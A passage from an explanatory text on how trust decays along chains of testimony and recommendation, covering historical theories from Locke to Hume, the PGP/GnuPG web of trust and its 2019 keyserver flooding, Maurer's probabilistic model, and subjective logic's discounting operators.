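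Theodorakopoulos and Baras use a discounting operation ⊗ and a fusion operation ⊕ that form a semiring, a structure in which two operations obey many of the rules of ordinary multiplication and addition. The way links are grouped doesn't change a chain's result, so Alice can extend the chain one link at a time without going back to the earlier links. Adding a link with the best possible opinion leaves the result unchanged, like multiplying by 1. The opinion "I don't know" acts like zero, so any chain that contains it also results in "I don't know". They add the ceiling rule to these standard properties.

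Very different rules fit this framework. One of the two schemes multiplies the trust values along a path. The other, called the distance semiring, combines them like electrical resistors in parallel, so links of a and b give 1/(1/a + 1/b). Five links of 0.9 come to 0.18, and even two links of 1 come to 0.5. Only a link with infinite trust would leave the chain's value unchanged, so on a scale that stops at 1 this rule lowers trust at every hop, even through a fully trusted intermediary.

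They also fit PGP into the framework. A PGP key is either valid or invalid. Once the user's program accepts a key as valid, certificates made with it count in full at whatever level of trust the user has given the signer, regardless of the length of the route by which the key became valid.

### Which rules decay

| Rule | Result for five links of 0.9 | Effect of a further imperfect link |
|---|---|---|
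| Product | 0.59 | Falls towards zero |
| Reversal formula | 0.66 | Falls towards a coin toss |
| Parallel resistors | 0.18 | Falls towards zero |
| Minimum | 0.90 | Falls only if the new link is the weakest |
| Yes-or-no closure | Yes | None |
| Hop limit of three, with no other discount | No | None up to the limit, then total loss |

The minimum is the right rule when only the weakest link matters. *Solving Multi metric Network Problems* gives the example of cryptographic keys that protect the links between parts of a system. An attacker needs to break only one link to get the traffic and will choose the weakest, so adding strong links does not make the route easier to attack.

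Under yes-or-no closure, Alice trusts everyone she can reach by following arrows. With only two values, trust cannot rise above "yes", but someone has to set the threshold for drawing an arrow. If the threshold is 0.6, a chain of ten links at 0.6 produces the same "yes" as long personal acquaintance, although the product of the links is about 0.006. Measured by the underlying link strengths, closure therefore neither reduces trust along a chain nor caps it.

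Under a hop limit, which PGP also uses, a friend of a friend may count in full while the next person in the chain counts for nothing. This is hard to defend as a description of evidence, but the rule needs no probabilities, and a trustor who multiplies probabilities may end up with a hop limit anyway. If every link is 0.9 and Alice acts only on values of at least 0.5, she will accept six links (0.53) but not seven (0.48). With reversals, the chance of a correct answer never drops below 0.5, so that threshold would never stop her, but a threshold of 0.6 would stop her after seven links. EigenTrust's restart weight is another source of decay.

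### Witnesses and copyists

The argument that testimony weakens as it is passed on is much older than computing. John Locke made it in a passage of the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), which Earman also reprints. He started from a rule of English law under which courts accepted an attested copy of a record as proof, but not a copy of that copy, however credible the people who attested it. Locke thought the same held for testimony in general. A credible man who vouches for what he knows gives good proof, an equally credible man who repeats his report gives weaker proof, and a third who repeats it from the second gives weaker proof still.

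Locke described this per-hop decay and also stated an upper limit on probability: "No probability can rise higher than its first original." He was criticizing people who find an old claim more convincing because a long chain of people has repeated it. He blamed the losses on passion, self-interest, carelessness and misunderstanding, but did not quantify them.

*A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, published anonymously in 1699 and later attributed by scholars to George Hooper, a bishop, treats certainty as money. If a reporter who gives five sixths of certainty tells you that £1,200 is yours, the news is worth £1,000. If you hear it from an equally credible person who is only repeating that report, it is worth five sixths of £1,000, or about £833. The same arithmetic applies to money due in the future. At 6% interest, a sum payable in twelve years is worth about half as much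 today. Likewise, a report passed through twelve people, each with a credibility of 100/106, falls to about half certainty. If each has a credibility of 100/101, it takes about seventy people to fall that far.

This is pⁿ, the formula for relays who convey nothing when they fail. Hooper added that at half certainty the report is as likely to be true as false. That follows only if every report that goes wrong on the way is false, but a garbled report may be true by luck. Hooper's point about writing is sounder, since certainty is lost at each transmission and writing requires fewer of them. If one written copy lasts a century and each new copy has a credibility of 100/101, the record takes about 7,000 years to fall to half certainty.

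John Craig's 1699 Latin treatise, translated into French in 2011 as *Principes mathématiques de théologie chrétienne*, subtracts a fixed amount of evidence for each intermediary instead of multiplying as Hooper did. Craig supposed that each further witness in an oral chain removes a tenth of what one original witness provides, so ten of them use it up, whereas under Hooper's rule some evidence always remains. He also subtracted a penalty for age, which is a hundredth of the original evidence after fifty years and grows with the square of the time elapsed. On these assumptions, spoken evidence from the four evangelists would run out after about 800 years and their written evidence after 3,150. Craig concluded that Christ must return before the written evidence runs out.

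The later date depends mostly on Craig's penalty for age and very little on intermediaries. He gave the written record a starting value of 40 units and assumed it was recopied every 200 years, losing a hundredth of a unit each time. Over 3,150 years, copying removes about 0.15 units, and the penalty for age removes nearly all the rest. Craig offered no evidence for the size of that penalty, and Laplace called his analysis faulty.

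Craig's addition makes more sense on a reading by Stephen Stigler, quoted in MacTutor's *John Craig*. Stigler takes Craig's "probability" to be the logarithm of the ratio of how likely the testimony would be if the history were true to how likely it would be if the history were false. These logarithms add up across independent witnesses, but along a chain they fall by smaller and smaller steps, not equal ones. With a 10% chance of reversal at each hop, the natural logarithm is 2.20 after one hop, 1.52 after two and 1.13 after three.

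David Hume's theory of belief led him to the problem in *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume held that belief is the liveliness of an idea. An idea gets its liveliness from something present to the senses or memory, such as the words on a page, and loses a little at every step of inference. Ancient history reaches the reader through an enormous number of steps, so the theory implies that nobody should still believe that Julius Caesar existed. Yet Hume thought it contrary to common sense that later generations would ever doubt this, provided that learning and printing continued. He also mentioned a well-known argument against Christianity in which every link in the chain of testimony is merely probable. He conceded that if this were the true way to look at history, all history would eventually lose its force.

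Hume answered that the links are all of one kind, since each depends on the fidelity of printers and copyists. "After we know one we know all of them," he wrote, and so the mind moves along the chain without weighing each step. As he presents it, this is a psychological point, which explains why people still believe in Caesar but gives them no better reason to. The tenth copyist is no less likely to make a mistake because he resembles the other nine. A better argument, close to Hume's, is that links of the same kind may succeed or fail together, while multiplying their reliabilities assumes they are independent.

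### When links do not fail independently

If five relays are each faithful nine times in ten and fail independently, all five are faithful 59% of the time. If they all fail on the same occasions, perhaps because they share a bad telephone line, the figure is 90%, the same as for one relay. If no two ever fail on the same occasion, each spoils a different tenth of the messages and the figure is 50%. The same five reliabilities are therefore compatible with anything between 50% and 90%. The minimum rule gives the top of that range, and subtracting a tenth for each relay, much as Craig did for witnesses, gives the bottom. Choosing one of these rules therefore requires judging whether failures coincide.

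Hume's copyists probably belong nearer the top. Suppose a historian thinks it equally likely that the copying trade was careful and never erred, or careless and spoiled one copy in five. Any single copy is then faithful with probability 0.9. Treating twenty successive copies as independent would give 0.12, but here what the historian learns about one copyist is evidence about the rest. The correct figure is just over 0.5, because a careful trade would preserve the text through any number of copies.

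Reliability can also depend on the message. In another of Laplace's examples, a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn of 1,000. If he has no reason to prefer one false number to another, the chance that he is right is 0.9. If he has bet on 79, and so names it one time in nine when he lies, the chance drops to 0.075. A relay's record with ordinary messages is a poor guide to his reliability on a message he wants Alice to believe. If all the relays want her to believe it, their good records offer little protection, even in a short chain.

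The reversal formula gives the chance that a message arrives as its author sent it. This equals the chance that the answer is true only if the author was right and yes and no were equally likely beforehand. For example, in Laplace's version, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white, and the same witness, with no money at stake, reports that the white ball came out. Although he tells the truth nine times in ten, the chance that the ball was white is below 1%.

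### Going back to the original

The legal rule that Locke described keeps every proof within one step of the record. Alice can do something similar by asking Claire directly, and then it no longer matters how many friends the message passed through. A relay in the middle of a chain can also go back to the source. If the twentieth relay reads Claire's original note, only his own mistakes and those of later relays can affect the message.

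Even occasional checks against the original message keep its accuracy from falling to 50%. Suppose each relay reverses 10% of messages but has a 10% chance of consulting the original instead of the previous relay. As the chain grows, the chance that the message is correct levels off at about 0.64. If relays consult the original half the time, it levels off at about 0.83.

A digital signature lets Alice check the wording without contacting Claire. Claire computes a code from her exact words using a private key that only she holds. Anyone with her public key can test whether the code matches the words, and changing even one word makes the test fail. Relays can still lose or reverse the message, so the chance that a usable message arrives still falls as pⁿ, but a message that arrives with a valid signature is what Claire wrote.

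Every signature in a chain of recommendations can be valid even if Bob is wrong about Claire and Claire is wrong about Eric, so signatures do not remove the decay that comes from doubtful judgement. Alice also has to know that the public key is really Claire's. If no common authority can tell her, she must rely on people who vouch for the key, and Theodorakopoulos and Baras point out that she must then repeat the process for any of them whose own keys she does not know.

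## The PGP web of trust: thresholds and depth limits

A public key comes labelled with a name and an email address, but anyone can generate a key and put Frank's name on it. If Alice encrypts a message with an impostor's key, the impostor can read it and Frank can't. She could phone Frank and compare a short code computed from the key, but she can't do that with everyone she writes to. PGP therefore lets people certify one another's keys. A certification is a statement that a key belongs to a certain person, signed with the certifier's own key.

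### Validity and owner trust

A key is valid if it belongs to the person it names. Owner trust is Alice's opinion of how carefully that person checks other people's keys before certifying them, so it is a form of referral trust. Alice may know that Frank's key is valid because he gave it to her in person, but assign him low owner trust because he certifies any key a stranger shows him. According to O'Reilly's *Trust, Validity, and Authority*, most people confuse validity with trust, and even experts sometimes do.

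In classic PGP, the program calculates key validity, while Alice sets owner trust by hand for each person. Maurer notes in *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure* (1996) that the program does not infer who is trustworthy. One reason is privacy, since a certification reveals only that a key belongs to Frank, but a published opinion of his judgement could be sensitive.

Suppose Frank's key becomes valid and he certifies Gina's. His certification has no effect until Alice gives him owner trust herself, however highly Bob thinks of him. According to Maurer, Alice can authenticate a key if and only if an unbroken chain of certifications leads to it and she trusts every certifier in the chain. Only validity passes along the chain, not trust in people, so the classic rule avoids the automatic transitivity that Christianson objects to.

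### GnuPG's rule

The current manual page, GnuPG's *How to change the configuration*, gives the default thresholds as one fully trusted certifier or three marginally trusted ones, and the default maximum depth of a chain as five. GnuPG works outwards from Alice's own key:

1. Alice's own key is valid.
2. Any key that Alice has certified herself is valid.
3. Any other key is valid if one person with full owner trust has certified it, or three people with marginal owner trust have. The certifiers' own keys must already be valid.
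4. The chain from Alice's key to the new one must be no more than five steps long.

Say Alice has met Bob, Carol and Dana, certified their keys, and given each of them marginal owner trust. All three have certified Frank's key, so it passes the validity test. If Dana then revokes her certification, Frank's key has only two marginal certifiers and fails the test, although nothing about Frank or his key has changed. Alice can make it pass again by raising Bob's owner trust to full, because Bob's certification is then enough without Carol's.

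Another program might have accepted Frank's key with only Bob's and Carol's certifications, because two marginal certifiers are enough under Walfield's additive rule. According to the feature request *Support gpg's `--marginals-needed` option*, Sequoia PGP, a newer program for the same kinds of key, had no equivalent of GnuPG's setting for the number of marginal certifiers. Two people with the same certifications and the same opinions of their friends can therefore get different answers about Frank's key. Both thresholds are conventions, since neither is based on how often Alice expects a marginal certifier to be wrong.

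### Five steps and then nothing

GnuPG's maximum depth is a hop limit. If the limit is five steps and a single chain of people, all with full owner trust, connects Alice's key to Frank's, then Frank's key is as valid at five steps as at two, but it is not valid at six.

One reason to limit path length is to limit how many people Alice has to rely on, as Reiter and Stubblebine argue in *Path Independence for Authentication in Large-Scale Systems* (1997). One false certification anywhere on a path is enough to mislead her, so a shorter path gives fewer people the chance. This argument is weaker in classic PGP, because Alice has already approved every certifier by hand. The request to Sequoia PGP instead describes the limit as a way to save computing time, and as possibly unnecessary because Sequoia's search is already fast.

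The limit also applies only to the steps that Alice's program can detect. Suppose Bob certifies Frank's key without meeting him, because Bob's program found a four-step chain to it and rated it valid. Alice's program then counts two steps, from her to Bob and from Bob to Frank, although her assurance depends on a chain of five. Maurer advises against certifying keys on this basis, since it can have hidden effects on users who would not have accepted the longer chain.

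GnuPG lets certifiers record how carefully they checked a key. Level 1 means that they did not verify it, level 2 that they checked casually, and level 3 that they checked extensively, for example by examining a passport. Level 0, the default, makes no particular claim, and GnuPG does not ask certifiers to choose a level unless they turn that option on. When GnuPG calculates validity, it disregards only level 1 certifications, so a level 0 certification counts as much as a level 3 one.

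### Trust signatures

OpenPGP, the open standard that PGP-compatible programs share, also has a way for Alice to delegate the choice of certifiers. Callas (2007), in *OpenPGP Message Format*, defines a trust signature as a certification with two extra numbers, a level and an amount:

| Level | What the signer asserts about the key's owner |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond an ordinary certification that the key is valid |
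| 1 | The owner is a trusted introducer, whose certifications of other keys should count |
| 2 | The owner is a "meta introducer", who may appoint trusted introducers |
| n | The owner may issue trust signatures of level n − 1 |

The trust amount runs from 0 to 255. Values below 120 mean partial trust and values of 120 or more mean complete trust. Programs should normally use 60 and 120, respectively. The signer can also limit the scope to names and addresses that match a pattern. *OpenPGP* (Wouters, 2024), the standard that replaced the 2007 one, keeps the levels, the amounts and the scope limit.

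Suppose Alice's employer has a security office, and she gives its key a trust signature of level 2 and amount 120, limited to addresses at the company's domain. The office gives each branch a level 1 trust signature, and the branches certify the keys of their staff. Alice's program now accepts a staff key certified by the Lisbon branch, although she has never set owner trust for anyone in Lisbon. But the branch can't appoint certifiers of its own, because a level 1 introducer can issue only ordinary certifications. If the branch certifies a key for an address at Alice's bank, the scope limit excludes it.

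Trust in certifiers passes along this chain only because Alice agreed to it, and only to the depth and within the scope she set. She doesn't choose the branches, so if the office appoints a careless one, she depends on it for every address at that domain. GnuPG follows trust signatures in its default mode, while its "classic" mode uses the original web of trust from PGP 2.

Maurer uses similar levels and thinks that trust decreases very quickly along a path of recommendations, so a reasonable system would use only a few levels. To save Alice from entering a number for each one, Maurer suggests setting her trust in a person at level i to αⁱ, where α is below 1. With α = 0.8, she would trust someone at 0.8 to certify keys, at 0.64 to recommend certifiers, and at 0.51 to recommend people who recommend certifiers. The amount in a trust signature does not automatically decrease with level in this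 way.

### Probabilities in place of thresholds

Under GnuPG's rule, Alice cannot express that she is 90% sure of Bob's key, and she gets no figure for how sure she should be of Frank's. Maurer's model represents both as probabilities. Alice starts with a set of statements, such as "this key is Bob's", "Bob is trustworthy as a certifier" and "Bob certified Frank's key", and assigns a probability to each. Her confidence in Frank's key is the probability that enough of these statements hold for her to derive that the key is his.

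If Alice is 0.9 sure of Bob's key, trusts Bob at 0.7 and gives his certification of Frank's key 0.8, her confidence in Frank's key is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, assuming the three are independent. A separate path through Carol, with values of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, gives 0.612. The probability that at least one path holds is 1 − (1 − 0.504)(1 − 0.612), or about 0.81.

Now suppose that Bob and Carol both certify Zoe's key, with the same values as before, and only Zoe certifies Frank's. Alice's confidence in Zoe's key is 0.81. She trusts Zoe at 0.7 and gives Zoe's certification 0.95, so her confidence in Frank's key is 0.537. Both paths to Frank pass through Zoe, so both fail if she does.

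Maurer also shows that the same few people can add little confidence by vouching for one another. With the two separate paths, Alice's confidence in Frank's key is 0.808. Bob's certification of Carol's key raises it to 0.825, Carol's certification of Bob's key raises it only to 0.828, and Carol's recommendation of Bob brings it to 0.838. If Alice instead adds a third separate path to the original two, with all three values at 0.8, her confidence rises to 0.906.

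Confidence also falls with distance, as it doesn't in GnuPG. The table takes a single chain in which every certifier has full owner trust in GnuPG, and in which each of Maurer's probabilities is 0.9. Every added certifier brings two more factors, one for the person and one for the certification:

| Steps from Alice's key | GnuPG | Confidence in Maurer's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valid | 0.90 |
| 2 | Valid | 0.73 |
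| 3 | Valid | 0.59 |
| 4 | Valid | 0.48 |
| 5 | Valid | 0.39 |
| 6 | Not valid | 0.31 |

Alice can then choose a threshold for each situation. In Maurer's example, a confidence of 0.3 might satisfy her that a birthday invitation is from Bob, but she would want far more before relying on the signature on an important contract. By default, GnuPG applies the same rule to both.

Maurer's rules also block circular arguments, because Alice must establish that a key is Bob's before a recommendation signed with it counts. Suppose Alice trusts Bob highly, even to recommend other certifiers, but has only Xavier's certification that a particular key is Bob's, and she knows nothing about Xavier. She then finds a recommendation of Xavier signed with that key. She can derive nothing from the certification and the recommendation together, since Xavier could have made both the key and the recommendation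 himself.

The work of computing an exact answer, however, can grow exponentially with the number of paths, although Alice can ignore paths that matter little and still get a figure that errs on the low side. She also has to supply precise probabilities. Few people could say whether they trust Bob at 0.7 or 0.8, and those who wouldn't choose between "marginal" and "full" are unlikely to try. Maurer himself doubted whether such values would ever be widely used.

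### Counting independent paths

Reiter and Stubblebine's method requires less of the user. It searches for several short paths to a key that share no certifiers, and Alice decides how many she needs.

Their stricter measure counts disjoint paths, which have no intermediate key in common. If an attacker controls k keys and k + 1 disjoint paths agree about Frank's key, at least one path avoids the attacker, so the key they agree on is correct as long as the other certifiers are honest and careful. Their looser measure is the smallest number of keys whose removal would break every path. For example, if each pair of three paths shares a key but no key is on all three, removing any single key leaves at least one path intact.

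GnuPG's threshold of three is a similar but weaker safeguard, because GnuPG doesn't check how the certifiers' own keys were validated. Suppose Alice has given marginal owner trust to Bob, Carol and Dana, and the keys she holds for them are valid only because Hugo, whom she trusts fully, certified them. Hugo could have generated those keys himself and used them to certify a false key for Frank. GnuPG would count three certifiers, while Reiter and Stubblebine's method would find only one disjoint path, because every path runs through Hugo.

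In July 1996, Reiter and Stubblebine opened PathServer, a website that searched a database of PGP certifications for disjoint paths of limited length. It carried out more than 2,000 searches in about four months. Users didn't have to trust the site, because they could fetch the certifications themselves and check that each path existed. Finding the largest set of disjoint paths is NP-hard once the limit is four or more intermediate keys, so no known method is fast on every large graph. PathServer used approximate methods that may miss some paths but never report more than exist, so their errors can make a user too cautious but not too trusting.

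Two paths with no key in common are not necessarily independent, since they can come from two close friends who plan a fraud together or from one person with two false identities. Reiter and Stubblebine leave the user to spot such cases. In their later paper, *Authentication Metric Analysis and Design* (1999), they add that overlapping paths are only part of the difficulty, since it is often unclear what a certificate means. No way of counting helps if an attacker controls every key that has certified Frank's, because the attacker can then issue the same certifications for a false key.

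### The graph of real keys

How well these rules work depends on how many certifications people have made. In October 2014 the web of trust contained roughly four million email addresses. But a key that nobody else has certified gains nothing from the web, so Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011) examined how the keys were connected in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*. They identified the web's strongly connected components, groups of keys in which a chain of certifications leads from every key to every other. They also studied how many keys a user could verify, how long the chains were and whether alternative chains existed. Chain length matters because GnuPG stops at five steps, and alternative chains matter because a user with only marginally trusted certifiers needs three such certifiers to verify a key.

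Figures for the public graph set only an upper limit on what Alice can use, because the graph records the certifications people publish but not owner trust, which they keep on their own computers. Alice can't use a three-step path to Frank if she has never given owner trust to the people along it. Maurer similarly calls it somewhat misleading to describe a web of certificates as a "web of trust".

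The links that connect honest users can also spread forged certifications from a compromised key. Few key pairs in the global collection are cryptographically weak, but under reasonable assumptions an attacker who exploited weak ones could affect about 70% of the strong set, the largest strongly connected component of the web of trust.

### The flooding of 2019

For many years, Alice's program got other people's certifications from public keyservers, which copied new data from one another and never deleted any. Anyone could attach a certification to anyone else's key without the owner's consent, and the standard didn't limit how many certifications a key could have.

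In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers attached tens of thousands of junk certifications to the keys of two well-known OpenPGP developers. GnuPG became very slow or stopped working for people who downloaded the flooded keys. The keyservers could not remove the junk, and the same attack would have worked on any other key.

In July 2019 GnuPG changed its defaults so that it discarded other people's certifications when it fetched a key from a keyserver. The current manual still lists "self-sigs-only" among the default keyserver options, which keeps only the signatures that a key made on itself. Many users moved to keys.openpgp.org, a keyserver that had opened that June. It removed certifications by other people and published an email address only after its owner had confirmed it by email. Both measures stopped the flooding, but they also removed the certifications on which the web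 of trust depends. A user who fetches Frank's key either way gets none of the certifications that might have shown it to be his.

This failure arose because the system for distributing keys let strangers add unlimited data to a key. The rule for passing on validity did not cause it. The junk certifications came from keys to which nobody had given owner trust, so no number of them could have made a false key valid. Maurer's probabilities or a count of disjoint paths would not have helped, because GnuPG failed before it had anything to evaluate.

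Low use was the older problem, and probably the more important one, since dropping other people's certifications by default in 2019 would have been much harder if most users had relied on them. According to GnuPG's wiki, most people don't want to maintain a list of whom they trust as certifiers, and without one the program verifies only the keys they certify themselves. Even security-conscious users rarely do this work thoroughly, according to the manual, although it describes its evidence as anecdotal. GnuPG says they tend instead to accept the first key they see for an address and become suspicious only if it changes. Its experimental "trust on first use" mode automates this habit. The mode requires very little effort but provides much weaker security, because it can't detect a fake first key.

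The rule has weaknesses, such as its sudden cut-off and its failure to account for shared certifiers, but nothing suggests that they drove users away. A more accurate rule would have required even more effort from people who were already unwilling to set owner trust.

Breuch's *Web Key Directory and other key exchange methods for OpenPGP* (2022) describes keyservers and the web of trust as how people "historically" checked keys. In 2026 GnuPG still has the same thresholds and depth limit, but by default it looks for a missing key on the user's computer and then in a Web Key Directory, where the web server for Frank's email domain supplies his key. Alice then relies on whoever runs that domain rather than on a chain of acquaintances.

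Some channels still distribute certifications. GnuPG keeps them by default when it fetches a key from an LDAP server, a type of directory that many organisations run for their staff. Sequoia PGP's user guide describes certification authorities that are trusted only for addresses in a chosen domain. An organisation can therefore certify its members' keys and distribute the certifications itself, so each outsider needs to make only one trust decision.

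## Subjective logic: discounting an opinion by trust in its source

Subjective logic records a lack of evidence separately, as uncertainty, whereas Maurer's probabilities don't show how much evidence they are based on. Its discounting operator carries that uncertainty along the chain.

### Opinions and the evidence behind them

An opinion is written (b, d, u, a). Belief b is the weight Alice gives to a statement being true, disbelief d is the weight she gives to its being false, and uncertainty u is the weight she gives to neither. These three add up to 1. The fourth number, a, is the base rate. Jøsang built the logic on Dempster–Shafer theory, an older theory of evidence, and took from it the idea of leaving some weight unassigned.

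Alice converts an opinion into a single probability, its expected value, by multiplying the uncertainty u by the base rate a and adding the result to the belief b, which gives b + au. With a base rate of 0.5, the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) has an expected value of 0.8. If she has no evidence, her opinion is (0, 0, 1) and its expected value is the base rate.

Jøsang, Marsh and Pope (2006), in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, show how to convert experience into an opinion. If Alice has had r good experiences and s bad ones, she adds 2 to their total to get n = r + s + 2. Her belief is then r/n, her disbelief is s/n and her uncertainty is 2/n.

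Seven good experiences and one bad one give (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Seven hundred good and one hundred bad give about (0.873, 0.125, 0.002), so the ratio of belief to disbelief stays at 7 to 1 but the uncertainty almost disappears. The added 2 works like two imaginary past experiences, which the base rate divides between good and bad. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected value is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), the same estimate that Sun and colleagues use for forwarded packets.

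Each opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate between 0 and 1 is. With no experience and a base rate of 0.5, the curve is flat. Good experiences shift its weight toward 1, bad ones shift it toward 0, and a long record makes it narrow. The main mathematical objection to subjective logic, discussed later, concerns the shape of this curve.

### The discounting operator

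Let Alice's opinion of Bob as a recommender be (b₁, d₁, u₁) and Bob's opinion of Eric be (b₂, d₂, u₂). Alice's derived opinion of Eric is then:

- b = b₁b₂
- d = b₁d₂
- u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂

Alice adopts Bob's belief and disbelief about Eric in proportion to her belief in Bob, and the rest becomes uncertainty. She keeps the base rate from Bob's opinion.

In a longer chain, Alice can start the calculation from either end and get the same answer, but swapping the opinions changes it. If she distrusts Bob (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and he trusts Eric (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), she ends up with (0.08, 0.01, 0.91), which is close to no opinion. If the opinions are swapped, so that she trusts Bob and he distrusts Eric, she gets (0.08, 0.64, 0.28), a fairly firm warning about Eric. Discounting also requires the opinions in the chain to be independent, so nobody may appear in it twice.

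The next table shows a chain in which every link is the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1), which results from eighteen good experiences and no bad ones. Disbelief stays at 0 throughout.

| Links | Belief | Uncertainty | Expected value, base rate 0.1 | Expected value, base rate 0.5 | Expected value, base rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.905 | 0.98 |
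| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

Belief follows the product rule, but the belief Alice loses becomes uncertainty rather than disbelief. After twenty links her opinion is (0.12, 0, 0.88), meaning she knows very little about the target and has no evidence against them. A model that stores only the product would hold 0.12, which a reader could easily mistake for a negative judgment. Jøsang, Ažderska and Marsh (2012) make this their main objection to the plain product. The product works well for machine parts in series that must all function, where engineers can check the prediction, but nobody has reason to distrust a person merely because the chain leading to them is long.

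The expected value therefore falls towards the base rate instead of zero, and it hardly falls when the base rate is high. With a base rate of 0.9, a target at the end of twenty links scores 0.91, against 0.99 for someone Alice knows directly. A program that uses only expected values would treat the two almost alike, although the first score is mostly an assumption about people in general. Requiring a minimum belief as well as a minimum expected value would prevent this.

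Belief obeys the ceiling rule and falls at every imperfect link, but the expected value can rise. Suppose Bob considers Eric a poor mechanic, with an opinion of (0.2, 0.8, 0), and Alice's opinion of Bob is (0.5, 0, 0.5). With a base rate of 0.5, the expected value for Eric is 0.2 in Bob's opinion and 0.35 in Alice's. This seems right, because a bad report should lower Alice's expectation less when she doubts its source than when she trusts it fully.

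Discounting also limits how much evidence can pass through a recommender who is not fully trusted. If Alice's belief in Bob is 0.9 and Bob has had 1,000 good experiences with Eric, her derived opinion is equivalent to fewer than 18 good experiences of her own, and it would stay below 18 however many more Bob had. Encyclopedia.pub's *Evidence-based Subjective Logic* (2022) describes a variant that applies the weights to the underlying evidence instead.

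### Liars, strangers and honest towns

In the standard operator, Alice's distrust of Bob and her uncertainty about him have the same effect. If her opinion of a proven liar is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and her opinion of someone she has barely met is (0.1, 0, 0.9), the same recommendation from either has the same small effect on her. Jøsang and colleagues call this version "uncertainty favouring". In it, distrusting Bob means believing that he doesn't know the truth about Eric, so Alice ignores him.

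Alice might instead think that Bob consistently recommends the opposite of what he believes. The opposite-belief operator covers this case:

- b = b₁b₂ + d₁d₂
- d = b₁d₂ + d₁b₂
- u = u₁ + (b₁ + d₁)u₂

If Bob is distrusted, his praise now counts against Eric and his criticism counts in Eric's favour, on the principle that an enemy's enemy is a friend. When nobody is uncertain, this is the same as the reversal formula for relays, and a known liar can exploit it in the same way. Jøsang and colleagues recommend it only in situations where such behaviour is plausible, and doubt that it makes sense for chains of more than two links.

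A third operator, base-rate-sensitive discounting, is useful when the source is a stranger. Suppose a visitor to a town known for its honest citizens asks the first person he meets about mechanics. He hears that David is cheap but sometimes careless, while Eric costs more and always does a perfect job. The visitor has no evidence about his informant, so his opinion of the informant is (0, 0, 1) with a base rate of, say, 0.99. Under the standard operator, he has no reason to prefer Eric, which is unreasonable if nearly everyone in town gives good advice. The base-rate-sensitive operator therefore multiplies the informant's belief and disbelief by the expected value of the visitor's opinion, b₁ + a₁u₁, instead of by b₁ alone. The rest again becomes uncertainty.

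The table applies all three operators when Bob's opinion of Eric is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1):

| Operator | Alice distrusts Bob: (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), base rate 0.5 | Bob is a stranger in the honest town: (0, 0, 1), base rate 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0.08, 0.01, 0.91) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Opposite-belief | (0.16, 0.65, 0.19) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Base-rate-sensitive | (0.12, 0.015, 0.865) | (0.792, 0.099, 0.109) |

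Jøsang and colleagues warn that the base-rate-sensitive operator can produce near-certainty from very little evidence. If the stranger is completely sure about Eric, the visitor's belief becomes 0.99, although the visitor has no evidence that this particular stranger is honest. The researchers expect the problem to get worse on longer paths and suggest using the operator only for the last link.

Longer paths bring a second difficulty, because this operator's result depends on which end the calculation starts from. Suppose a recommendation passes through ten strangers, each of whom knows nothing about the next except the base rate of 0.99. If the visitor first works out his opinion of the tenth stranger, it is still (0, 0, 1), with an expected value of 0.99, so his belief in the recommendation is 0.99, as if there had been only one stranger. If he starts from the recommendation and works back,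 he multiplies by 0.99 ten times and gets 0.90, which at least reflects the number of people involved.

Jøsang returned to the subject in a 2016 book, *Subjective Logic*. According to *Audun Josang*, a summary of his ideas by Deep Insights, discounting now multiplies the source's belief by the referrer's "projected probability", another name for the expected value b + au. The base-rate-sensitive operator uses the same rule for belief. On the chain of (0.9, 0, 0.1) links with a base rate of 0.5, this rule lowers belief from 0.90 to 0.855 at the second link, whereas the standard operator lowers it to 0.81.

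### What a recommendation is worth in the classroom game

None of these operators came from a model of how recommenders behave. Muller and Schweitzer (2013), in *On Beta Models with Trust Chains*, built such a model and illustrated it with a classroom game. A teacher secretly assigns each of thirty students an integrity between 0 and 1. On each of her turns, Alice gets a classmate, such as Eric, and decides whether to trust him. If she does, she gains two points with a probability equal to his integrity and otherwise loses one. If she doesn't, her score stays the same. Trusting him therefore gains her points on average if his integrity is above one third. The beta distribution that matches her record with Eric represents everything she knows about his integrity.

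The next day, the teacher lets Alice ask Bob about his own dealings with Eric. With a probability equal to his integrity, Bob gives his true record, and otherwise he makes one up. The game uses one number for both functional and referral trust. If Bob reports eight successes and two failures when every student has had only nine turns, he is certainly lying, but after a hundred turns the report is plausible. How Bob lies also matters. A good friend might invent a record close to the truth, so even his lies would be informative, while another classmate might invent an unrelated one.

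Muller and Schweitzer prove that Alice can't form an opinion of Eric without assuming something about how Bob lies. In general, she also needs to know how many dealings students are likely to have had. She doesn't need the second if liars always invent a record of the same length as the real one.

In one of their examples, Alice has had six good dealings and five bad ones with Bob, so she puts his honesty at 7/13, or 0.54. Bob reports eight good dealings and four bad ones with Eric. Her estimate of Eric then depends on what Bob does when he isn't being honest:

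| When Bob isn't being honest, he | Estimate of Eric's integrity | Operator with the same expected value |
|---|---|---|
| reports the true record anyway | 0.64 | None needed, as Alice can accept the report in full |
| invents a random record of the same length | 0.58 | Base-rate-sensitive |
| swaps the successes and failures | 0.51 | Opposite-belief |

The matches in the last column are exact, and they hold for any records as long as every base rate is 0.5. The standard operator gives 0.57. It also fits the random liar, except that it puts Bob's honesty at 6/13 instead of 7/13, because it counts all of Alice's uncertainty about him as dishonesty. A designer who chooses an operator is therefore also choosing a theory of how people lie, perhaps without realising it, and Muller and Schweitzer urge designers to state that theory.

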